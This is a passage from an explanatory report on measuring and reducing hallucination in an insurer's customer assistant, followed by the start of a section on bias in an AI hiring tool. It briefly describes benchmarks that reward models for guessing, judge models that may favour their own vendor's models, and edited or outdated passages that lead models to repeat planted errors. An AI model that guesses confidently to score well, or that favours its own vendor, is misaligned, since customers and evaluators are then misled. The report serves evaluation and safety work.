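Tests built around professional work come closer to what a deployer needs. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, tested commercial legal research tools on about 200 questions. The tools searched legal databases before answering, much as the insurer's assistant searches policies. They still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, counting both misstatements of the law and citations that did not support the claim. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% without the databases.

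Two of the products, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, each had a hallucination rate of about 17%. But Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or refusals to more than 60%. More than two in five of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were therefore hallucinated. The products have changed a great deal since, so these figures are not a sound basis for choosing one today.

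Newer tests are stricter about invented material. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a test by the legal software company Harvey, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. The model being tested works as an agent to produce legal documents. Three judge models grade each document against a list of criteria and check it against the source files. A document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

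A model's error rate looks far worse when counted per document than per statement. If a model gets 99.5% of its statements right and a document contains 100 statements, about 39% of documents will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. The insurer should count whole replies, because a customer who receives four correct sentences and one wrong deadline has received a wrong answer.

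The medical test closest to insurance work comes from Wisedocs. It covers long, fragmented medical records like those claims staff review, and an answer passes only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. The version that Artificial Analysis runs has 60 questions, each asked three times. With only 60 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a five-point gap between two models may be due to chance.

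Another test, GDP.pdf, has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. The judge model receives the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the documents. It can check whether the answer includes a required figure, but it will probably miss an invented detail that no criterion mentions. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model finds the required information than that it avoids inventing details.

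In finance, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that models scored between 60% and 90% in evaluations of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. On each test, as little as three percentage points separated the top 15 models. Newer models have come out since, but a gap that small would still be a poor reason to choose one vendor over another, because the insurer's own documents and prompt could easily make a bigger difference.

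General rankings are also a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for its intended use. The research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work to do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The models might have done better on simpler work, but Epoch could only find out by trying them on its own tasks.

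### Building the insurer's own test

The insurer should test the whole assistant, with its prompt, document search and filters, on questions that customers have asked. Before launch, the questions can come from emails, web chats and phone transcripts, with personal details removed. Staff should draw them at random and keep the original wording.

A random sample may contain too few of the questions that matter most. If 5% of customers write in Spanish, 400 random messages will include only about 20 in Spanish. The insurer could instead test 300 English messages and 100 Spanish ones, then weight each language's error rate by its share of real messages. With 6 wrong answers in English (2%) and 12 in Spanish (12%), the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%. Dividing all 18 errors by 400 would give 4.5%, which is too high because a quarter of the test messages are in Spanish.

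The precision of the measured error rate depends on the number of questions. If 12 of 400 randomly chosen questions get wrong answers, the measured rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 5.2%. With 48 wrong out of 1,600, the range narrows to about 2.2% to 4%. If none of the 400 answers is wrong, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.75%, by the rule of three described earlier.

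The test needs **questions the assistant cannot answer**, with enough of each kind to show whether it admits this. Some customers ask about things their policy does not mention, or assume something false, such as "My policy covers my boat, so how do I claim?" Others ask whether the insurer will pay for a loss, a question the scope statement excludes. Staff can make more by taking an ordinary question and removing the relevant clause from a test copy of the document store. The assistant should then say that the supplied wording does not settle the matter, and any confident answer must have come from something other than that wording.

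The insurer should report these added questions separately, because it chose how many to include. It should also report how often the assistant declined questions that the policy does answer, because otherwise a version that transferred every customer to staff would appear perfect.

Before anyone sees the assistant's replies, a claims handler should write down the correct answer to each question, the policy clause that supports it and the date of that wording. Jackson and colleagues had to clarify some of their questions before anyone could grade the answers. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so they added the court and the year. The insurer cannot rewrite its customers' questions this way. If the answer depends on which policy the customer holds, the handler should record that the correct reply is to ask which one it is.

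The rule also has to cover replies that are partly right. If a customer has 30 days to report a theft and must also tell the police, an answer that gives only the deadline is true, but the customer could lose the claim by relying on it. A workable rule counts a reply as wrong if a customer who relied on it could lose money or cover. Under that rule, "about a month" might be acceptable for someone choosing a policy but wrong for someone whose theft happened 29 days ago.

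Two people should grade part of the sample separately, to check that they read the rule the same way. When most replies are right, high overall agreement can hide disagreement about which ones are wrong. Suppose both people grade the same 200 replies. They agree that 184 are right and 8 are wrong, and each marks another 4 as wrong that the other passed. They agree on 96% of all the replies, but on only half of the 16 that at least one of them marked wrong.

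Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each grader marked 6% of replies as wrong, so by chance they would agree on 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7% of them. Kappa is (0.960 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. The error rate is between 4% and 8%, depending on who is right about the disputed replies. A third person should settle those, and the insurer should then clarify the rule and regrade any earlier replies that the change affects.

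The insurer should ask each question more than once, because the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Jackson and colleagues ran their test ten times on a sample of models and found so little variation in the overall score that one run was enough. But their test had 6,000 questions, so chance differences averaged out. Chance affects the score more in a test of a few hundred questions. Repeating the test also shows the insurer which questions get inconsistent answers.

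If the assistant has a 3% chance of answering each question wrongly in each run, it will get about 14% of questions wrong at least once in five runs. If it always misreads the same few clauses, it will get only 3% of questions wrong, but it will get them wrong in every run. The average error rate is 3% in both cases, but in the second the insurer has a short list of clauses to deal with. The insurer should calculate its margin of error from the 300 questions, not the 1,500 answers from five runs, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

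The resulting share of wrong answers can be used as *p* in the earlier cost formula, unlike a published hallucination rate. For Fable 5.2, using the hallucination rate of 57% instead of the 12% share of wrong answers would give an expected loss of $285 per question instead of $60.

### When another model does the grading

Paying claims handlers to check replies is expensive, so many companies have a judge model compare each reply with the correct answer or the policy wording. The choice of judge affects the score. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges for three of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, with a newer model that agreed well with human graders. That change and an update to a fourth test moved most models' scores on its overall index by less than a point, but one model gained 2.7 points.

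Two measurements describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. If the true error rate is *t*, the judge correctly flags a share *t* × sensitivity of all answers and wrongly flags a share (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity). Adding the two and solving for *t* gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

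Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of the assistant's answers, the true error rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. Of 1,000 answers, about 67 are wrong, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 correct answers, so nearly half its flags are false alarms.

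The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which have to come from answers that people have graded. If the insurer estimates specificity from 200 right answers and the judge passes 190, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.92 to 0.98. The corrected error rate then ranges from 2.8% to 10.3%, which is too wide to be much use. Sensitivity is even harder to measure because the insurer needs wrong answers to test the judge on. At an error rate of 3%, it would have to grade 1,000 replies to find 30. It could write some false answers itself, but these may be easier for the judge to catch than the assistant's real mistakes.

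As with the lie detector described earlier, false alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. The same judge would flag 5.6% of answers if the assistant's error rate were 0.8%, its break-even point without human checks, and 5.0% if the assistant made no errors. The insurer could not reliably tell the two cases apart.

The insurer can do better by using the judge to decide which answers people read. In the batch of 1,000, a claims handler would read all 100 flagged answers and find the 53 that are wrong, then read a random 200 of the 900 that passed. If 3 of those 200 are wrong, about 13 or 14 of the 900 probably are too. The estimated share of wrong answers in the batch is again about 6.7%, with a plausible range of 5.6% to 9.2%. The handler reads 300 answers instead of 1,000, and the insurer does not need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

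A judge can also be less accurate for some kinds of answer than for others. It may miss more errors in Spanish, or score models from its own vendor too highly. To reduce vendor bias, Artificial Analysis uses Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models as judges in its test of office work. The insurer should compare its judge with human graders separately for each language, type of question and model it is considering.

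### Sorting the errors

Once the insurer has a list of wrong answers, it should be able to trace many of them to their cause using its logs. The policy in the document store may be out of date, or the search may have missed the right clause. The mistake counts as a model error only if the model received the right clause and misinterpreted it.

Those errors also differ in whether rewording the question can correct them. Kim and colleagues propose asking the question again in different words, without adding hints. If some version gets the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. If no version gets the right answer but some get a reply that expresses uncertainty, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

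About ten rewordings are enough in most cases, since labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on thirty (a kappa of about 0.8). When Kim and colleagues varied how randomly a Llama model chose its words, the labels agreed 85% of the time, although the model's replies matched exactly only 34% of the time. More rewordings can still change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, because one correct answer is enough.

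Their experiments used factual questions, not insurance policies, but the same check is easy to run on the assistant. Suppose it gets the theft deadline right when a customer writes "theft" but wrong when the customer writes "someone's had my bike away." The assistant then has a problem with phrasing, and changes to the prompt or settings may well solve it. Kim and colleagues found such remedies much less effective for confabulations, so if the assistant misreads a clause however the customer words the question, the insurer should expect to need more than a better prompt.

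## Reducing hallucination

A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, because its training rewarded guessing, or because the deployer's software gave it the wrong document. Fixing one of these causes may not affect the others. For example, replacing last year's policy wording with the current version will not stop an insurer's assistant from guessing when its search finds nothing.

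### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both main stages of training contribute to hallucination. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only from text that mentions it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong at this stage. Policy terms are arbitrary in the same way, since nothing about theft implies a deadline of 30 days rather than 60.

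In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the model into a useful assistant and judge their progress largely by benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess might earn the point, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one could give any credit for "I don't know."

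They propose telling the model a confidence target *t* and scoring it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *r* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*r* − (1 − *r*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*r* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *r* is greater than *t*, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the target. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a target of 50%, and a penalty of 9 points to 90%. With the invented figures from earlier, a right answer gains the insurer $4 and a wrong one loses it $496, or 124 times as much. Its assistant should therefore answer only when it is more than 99.2% likely to be right.

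### What the impossibility proofs show

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that any language model used as a general problem solver will answer some questions incorrectly. The proof treats the model as a computer program and the truth as a function that assigns an answer to each question, then shows that no program can learn every such function.

The proof does not establish how often this will happen. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but prove that developers can make the probability of meeting one as small as they like, given enough good training data and a suitable training method. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, for example, but the insurer's customers will probably never send one. Suzuki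 and colleagues do not show that any current model has had enough good training data.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets a minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often they are right. But post-training can push a model below that minimum by making it less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. The insurer cannot get its model's error rate from any of these proofs, and they are no reason to stop trying to lower it.

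### How well models know what they don't know

If guessing is partly a habit learned in training, different training or instructions should reduce it. Experiments published in 2026 partly support this. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o, an older model, was allowed to abstain. It answered 30% of the questions correctly and 13% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Its confidence on the same questions, measured before it had that option, predicted when it would abstain.

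*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small open-weight model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. An earlier attempt with similar rewards had produced a model that did not respond to the target. The paper attributes this to the training algorithm, which rescaled the rewards and usually erased the difference between a small penalty and a large one. Even with this corrected, accuracy fell nine points short of the 90% target.

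In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) suggest that one reason for the shortfall is that a model's confidence may roughly match its overall accuracy without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a model is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% of them right, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help decide which answers to withhold.

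In one simulation, a model had a 25% error rate, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, within the range that studies of factual questions typically report. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still discard about 28%, and this share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. Abstention can therefore make the insurer's assistant much safer, but the assistant would probably send staff many questions that it would have answered correctly. The insurer can reduce the number of these questions by giving the model better information.

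### Grounding answers in documents

The insurer's assistant grounds its answers in policy passages that a search program, called a retriever, selects for each question.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial products that work this way, one of them sold by their employer, CustomGPT.ai. They asked each of 1,000 factual questions three times. A model without documents got about 56% wrong, while the three products got 2% to 3% wrong. Grounding raised the median response time from 3 seconds to between 7 and 12, and the cost per question from $0.0006 to between $0.0018 and $0.10. The insurer will probably see a smaller improvement, because the test collection held one document per question, almost always containing the answer, while an insurer may have dozens of policies with similar clauses.

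Results on professional material are worse. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight grounded systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of their answers contained at least one unsupported claim. *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates that a financial chatbot already in service hallucinated in about 22% of 2,265 grounded answers. Reviewers flagged 960 for errors of some kind, and experts who inspected 434 of those confirmed 224 as hallucinations.

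*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) classified 20,682 failures from twenty models. In about 49% of them, the retriever had missed some or all of the necessary information. In about 45%, the model misunderstood what it received, and about 9% involved invented information.

When the retriever misses the passage, the outcome depends on whether the product declines to answer. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, the documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 questions. In 54 attempts each at these questions, Google's product answered 53 times, OpenAI's 12 and CustomGPT.ai's 9. Google's product got 33 of its 53 answers right by using the model's memory. That works for well-known facts, but a model is unlikely to have memorized the terms of one customer's policy. An attached source is also weak evidence that an answer is right. On questions the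 documents did cover, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and Google's product had retrieved passages for all of its wrong answers.

Changing the retriever can reduce hallucination, but the best choice depends on the model and the documents. Some retrievers match words, while others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On data protection law, Das and colleagues found unsupported claims in 20% of GPT-5's answers with a word-matching retriever and 36% with an embedding one. When the open-weight model Mixtral answered questions on the civil code, switching to embeddings reduced the share from 41% to 14%. The insurer should test each combination of model and retriever on its own policies.

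An outdated passage is harder to notice because it looks like a good match. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days." A retriever that compares embeddings scores both versions as almost equally relevant. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents can overturn answers the model would have gotten right without them.

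A fixed rule can exclude outdated facts from the search. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) reports that when the system had to answer, ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time. Excluding each old value from the search as soon as a new one contradicted it reduced that rate to nearly zero, though Yadav sells the product that does this.

When an insurer changes its policy wording, the old wording may still apply to existing customers. If a customer's policy began in March and the wording changed in June, the March wording may still govern a theft in July. The insurer should label each document with the policies and dates it covers, and have the software select the customer's version before the search begins. *Stale-Document Poisoning* found that date labels consistently reduced the problem of outdated documents, provided the labels were reliable.

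If the model has the right passage but misreads it, better retrieval will not help. The insurer can try a stronger model or shorter passages, and it can check the answer before the customer sees it.

### Checking quotations and looking up figures

The cheapest checks use ordinary software and cost almost nothing to run. The insurer can require the assistant to return the clause number and the exact words that support its answer. A program then searches the customer's policy for those words, ignoring differences in spacing, and blocks the reply if they are missing, which stops any invented quotation. The same check works for the ranking tool if it has to quote the line of an application that mentions a nursing license.

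A genuine quotation can still fail to support the answer. "We cover water escaping from a burst pipe" may match the policy word for word, while the policy's next sentence excludes homes that have been empty for 30 days. The program should therefore show the customer the whole clause. A quotation can also be irrelevant. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a repair tool that replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about its menu.

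For questions about deadlines, limits and excesses, the insurer can use the model only to identify the type of question. The software then finds the figure in the policy database and inserts it into a standard sentence. If the assistant needs to write more freely, the software can compare every figure in the draft with the database and block any that differ. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the similar example of comparing an interest rate in a model's answer with the latest central bank data.

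Software development shows why such look-ups remain useful as models improve. Programmers install packages by name, and models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names they gave were invented, rates no better than that of the best model of 2024. Searching the public package registry can identify every package that does not exist.

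Look-ups take staff time because someone has to build the database and keep it correct. They also fail when the model chooses the wrong entry. If a customer asks about a stolen bicycle and the assistant selects the deadline for burst pipes, the database will return an accurate figure that doesn't answer the customer's question.

### Telling the model when to abstain

The simplest instruction is to tell the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a longer prompt that asks the model to state its confidence and offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know." The longer prompt also lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The study tested both prompts on GPT-5 mini with questions about little-known facts, without giving it any documents. The results work out as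 follows.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| "Say I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM prompt | 36 | 20 | 44 |

Zong and colleagues criticize the simple instruction for making the model abstain too often. Their prompt keeps more right answers, but the simple instruction would be better for the insurer, which loses $500 on a wrong answer and $4 on a missing one. However, the simple instruction does not transfer well between models, and a small Llama model given it answered only 0.2% of the questions.

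Stating a larger penalty for wrong answers does not reliably make a model more cautious. When Zong and colleagues raised the stated penalty from 1 point to 100, about 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were still wrong. A model following the scoring rule would have answered only when more than 99% sure. A safer method is to have the model report a confidence score and have software withhold any answer below a threshold. At the same number of answers, 32% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong with this method, compared with 36% with the I-CALM prompt. The insurer should choose the threshold using graded answers from its own test, since a model that reports 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time.

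Abstention instructions can also fail when the passage is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small open-weight models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the relevant passage was missing, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer, they answered about 42%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Larger models may do better, but the instruction covers only missing information, so a model could follow it and still answer from an outdated theft clause.

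### Asking several times and comparing the answers

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently each time. The insurer can use this to detect uncertainty by asking the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Software then groups the answers by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

Here *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. If five answers all say 30 days, the entropy is 0. If four say 30 days and one says 60, it is 0.50, and if all five differ, it is 1.61. The assistant answers when the entropy is below a chosen limit and otherwise transfers the customer to staff.

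Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, so the method is useful but far from decisive. Generating five answers also costs about five times as much as generating one. Grouping the answers can go wrong if it relies on embeddings, because "30 days" and "60 days" may have similar embeddings. The insurer should have the software compare the numbers directly.

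The method misses any error that the model makes consistently. Pesaranghader and Li warn that entropy stays low when a model repeats the same wrong answer with high confidence. For example, an assistant that finds last year's clause every time will give the same wrong deadline all five times.

Using several different models reduces this problem. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) describes HUMBR, a system Meta uses to turn legal texts into instructions for its engineers. Four models each write four drafts, at different levels of randomness. HUMBR scores the similarity of every pair of drafts, with 65% of the weight on meaning and 35% on shared wording, and selects the draft closest on average to the others. If that draft scores below 0.8 out of 1, the system flags the question as ambiguous. Otherwise,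 a legal expert reviews and edits the draft.

In a blind comparison, lawyers preferred HUMBR's draft in 30 of 37 cases over one that a person wrote without AI help. The comparison was small and included only cases where both reviewers agreed.

| Share of drafts | People | HUMBR |
|---|---|---|
| No fault found | 28.0% | 44.5% |
| Missed key sections of the law | 28.0% | 0.8% |
| Contradicted the source | 4.7% | 2.5% |
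| Contained uncited references | 12.4% | 25.2% |

The test accounts for part of the difference in missed sections, because people had defined terms once for a whole document, and reviewers who saw only an extract counted the definitions as missing. The uncited references often came from models calculating figures that the law implied but did not state. An insurer might accept such calculations in a draft for a lawyer, but not in a reply to a customer.

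Sixteen drafts cost roughly sixteen times as much as one, but they don't have to take longer, because the models can run at the same time. The expense may be affordable for interpreting a regulation, which Fang and colleagues say used to take hours, but it would be harder to justify for every question about a stolen bicycle.

### Checking each claim against its source

Before a customer sees a reply, a support checker, usually a judge model, compares it with the source passages. It splits the reply into claims and decides whether the passages support, contradict or do not mention each one. The deployer can then withhold the reply, delete the unsupported claims or have a model rewrite them.

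*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a test of 400 cases in which RAGAS, a common automated checker, detected only 37% of failures. A checker will also approve a faithful summary of an outdated policy.

The measured benefit of rewriting unsupported claims depends heavily on which model judges the result. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used three judge models to assess answers in which a model had rewritten such claims. The share of answers containing hallucinations fell by 28 percentage points according to one judge, 21 according to another and only 1.5 according to the third. All three judges found fewer hallucinations when the tool deleted the claims instead. Deletion can remove correct details from the same sentence, but the insurer should still prefer it, or withhold the reply, because a rewritten claim may contain a new error.

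### Which methods need more than black-box access

An insurer that rents its model can use any of the methods described so far except the training method from He and colleagues. Other methods require access to the model's token probabilities or weights.

| Method | Access to the model | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding, quotation checks and look-ups | Black-box | Keeping documents and databases current |
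| Abstention prompts and reported confidence | Black-box | A graded test to set the threshold |
| Semantic entropy and HUMBR | Black-box | One model call for each extra answer |
| Support checker | Black-box | At least one call to the checker per reply |
| Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the next token | Token probabilities | Little, if the vendor supplies them |
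| Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a question with random parts of the network switched off | Weights | Several runs per question |
| Reading uncertainty from activations | Weights | Specialist staff |
| Training to follow a confidence target | Weights | Training data and computing power |

Token entropy takes little computation but can mislead, because it may be high when a model's probabilities are split between two ways of wording the same fact. Pesaranghader and Li mention that a company without access to the probabilities can use an open-weight model to calculate them for the finished text. But this measures the second model's uncertainty, and that model may not have learned the same facts as the first.

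### What happens when a company adds layers

Suppose the insurer's assistant gives 10,000 answers and 4% of them, or 400, are still wrong after grounding. The insurer adds a support checker that catches 70% of the wrong answers and mistakenly withholds 5% of the 9,600 right ones. These figures are illustrative. The second column shows the results if the checker shares some of the model's blind spots and catches only 40% of the wrong answers.

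| | Checker catches 70% | Checker catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withheld | 280 | 160 |
| Right answers withheld | 480 | 480 |
| All answers withheld | 760 | 640 |
| Wrong answers that reach customers | 120 | 240 |

If the insurer saves $4 on each answer sent and loses $500 on each wrong one, it would lose $160,000 without a checker. The better checker reduces the loss to about $23,000 and the weaker one to about $83,000, not counting the cost of running them. To break even, a checker would have to catch about 82% of the errors. The insurer could instead stop using the assistant for the questions where errors cost the most.

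The value of adding a second checker depends on the share it catches of the errors that the first one missed. Suppose each checker catches 70% of errors when used alone, and the first leaves 120 out of 400. If the two were independent, the second would catch 70% of those 120 and leave 36. But the errors that the first checker missed may be hard for the second to detect for the same reason, which would leave more than 36.

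Suppose 100 of the 400 errors come from outdated clauses, and both checkers compare answers with those same clauses, so neither can catch these errors. Each catches 280 of the other 300, which is still 70% of the total. Even if their misses among the 300 are unrelated, the second checker will leave about 1 of the 20 that the first missed, so about 101 errors reach customers instead of 36. The second checker prevents 19 errors and, with the same rate of false alarms, withholds about 456 more correct answers.

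Setiawan found a blind spot of this kind in a check that compared retrieved passages with the model's answer from memory. The check failed when the model's memory and the misleading passage contained the same error.

Repeated sampling has the same weakness. Fang and colleagues calculated how often 16 drafts, each with a 10% chance of error, would agree on a hallucination strongly enough to pass a 70% threshold. This would happen about once in 100 million cases if the drafts were independent, but about once in 10,000 if drafts from the same model had a correlation of 0.5. Even this calculation assumes that different models make errors independently, which may not hold if they learned from the same mistaken text or receive the same outdated clause.

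The insurer should therefore choose layers that rely on different information. A lookup in the policy database can catch an outdated deadline that a second reading of the document would miss. To measure the combined effect, the insurer should run all the layers on the same graded answers and count the errors that none of them catches.

### Expressing uncertainty instead of withholding answers

Yona and colleagues argue that reducing errors should not be the only aim. They would define a hallucination as a confident error, which excludes wrong answers that the model presents as doubtful. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each answer in a group, and about 60% of the answers are correct. Users would lose the correct answers if the model withheld the whole group, but they could keep them, and know to check, if it gave each answer with its confidence level.

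The hedges have to be informative. If a model adds "I may be wrong" to every reply, the reader can't tell which answers are doubtful. Yona and colleagues want a model to express doubt when it would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. They consider this more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model needs to report only its own uncertainty, not whether the answer is true. Current models usually sound confident even when they are unsure. The proposal would leave some errors unmarked, because a model can confidently give the same wrong answer every time.

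A common objection is that users often ignore hedges. A customer who reads "I think you have 60 days, but I'm not certain" may remember only the 60 days. Yona and colleagues address a related complaint, that people prefer decisive answers. They suggest marking only the date or line in doubt instead of hedging the whole reply, but they accept that users would have to learn to expect and interpret such warnings.

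A hedged answer is most useful to someone who can easily check it. If the ranking tool writes "nursing license: unclear, see work history," a trained recruiter can open the application and look. The insurer's customers are less able to resolve a doubt about their policy, and after *Moffatt* the insurer should not assume that a warning would excuse a wrong deadline. When an answer is uncertain, the insurer's assistant would do better to show the clause and transfer the customer to a claims handler.

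## Measuring and reducing bias

The ranking tool could summarize every application accurately and still put some groups of applicants at a disadvantage. An employer can check for this by comparing how often the tool advances real applicants from different groups, or by submitting the same application under two different names and seeing whether the result changes.

### Comparing selection rates

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool advances. If the tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.80. US agencies have long used a four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method harms the group with the lower rate. This tool would just pass, but the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out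 in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb."

The ratio does not account for how many people applied. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the tool advances 6 men and 4 women, the ratio is 0.67, but advancing one more woman and one fewer man would have made the rates equal. With 10,000 applicants in each group and rates of 50% and 48%, the ratio is 0.96, which is close to equal, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tests.

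The number of applicants needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which statisticians call 80% power. For rates of 30% and 24%, the employer needs about 855 applicants in each group. For 30% and 28%, it needs about 8,100.

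Few employers get that many applicants for one post, so most would have to combine data from several posts. The combined figures can mislead if men and women apply for different posts. If most women apply for the most competitive posts and most men apply for others, the combined figures will show a gap even if the tool advances men and women at the same rate within each post.

### Testing with matched pairs

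In a paired test, the employer submits one application under, say, a man's name and a woman's name, and records whether each version ranks high enough for an interview. The rest of the pile has to stay the same, because the tool ranks applicants against one another. Pairs in which both versions get the same result say nothing about the direction of any bias. If *b* pairs flip against women and *c* flip in their favor, McNemar's test compares the two:

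χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the name made no difference on average, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time.

Suppose 8% of pairs flip against women and 2% flip in their favor. The net gap is 6 points, the same as between 30% and 24%, but the employer needs only about 215 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. It would expect about 17 flips against women and 4 in their favor, giving a χ² of 6.9. A paired test needs far fewer cases than a comparison of separate groups because both versions in a pair have the same qualifications, so differences between applicants cannot obscure the effect of the name.

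The employer should use many names, since a single name may suggest age or social class as well as sex. It should also submit some applications twice under the same name to see how often the result changes. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, turned off random word choice as far as the settings allowed, but about 17% of scores still differed between identical prompts. This noise should not favor either group, but an employer that counted every changed result as discrimination would badly overstate the problem.

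### What the two tests miss

A test that changes only names cannot detect a proxy, a feature that stands in for group membership. If the tool marks down career gaps, which more women than men may have, it does so under either name, so changing the name does not change the result.

The employer can test a suspected proxy, such as a two-year employment gap, by submitting the same applications with and without it. If the gap lowers an applicant's chance of advancing by 10 percentage points, and 30% of women have one compared with 10% of men, it lowers women's selection rate by 3 points and men's by 1 point.

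Selection rates reflect proxies, including any the employer has not thought of, but they also reflect differences between the people who applied. Suppose the tool advances 40% of applicants with five years' experience and 10% of the rest, regardless of sex. If 67% of the men and 47% of the women have that experience, the tool advances about 30% of the men and 24% of the women. The employer could discover the source of this gap by comparing men and women with similar experience.

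The business should be careful about what else it adjusts for, because comparing only applicants with the same career gaps would hide the penalty for gaps. If nurses with three years' experience do the job as well as those with five, the five-year preference is also an unnecessary barrier.

Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex, which makes selection rates harder to calculate.

### What experiments on language models have found

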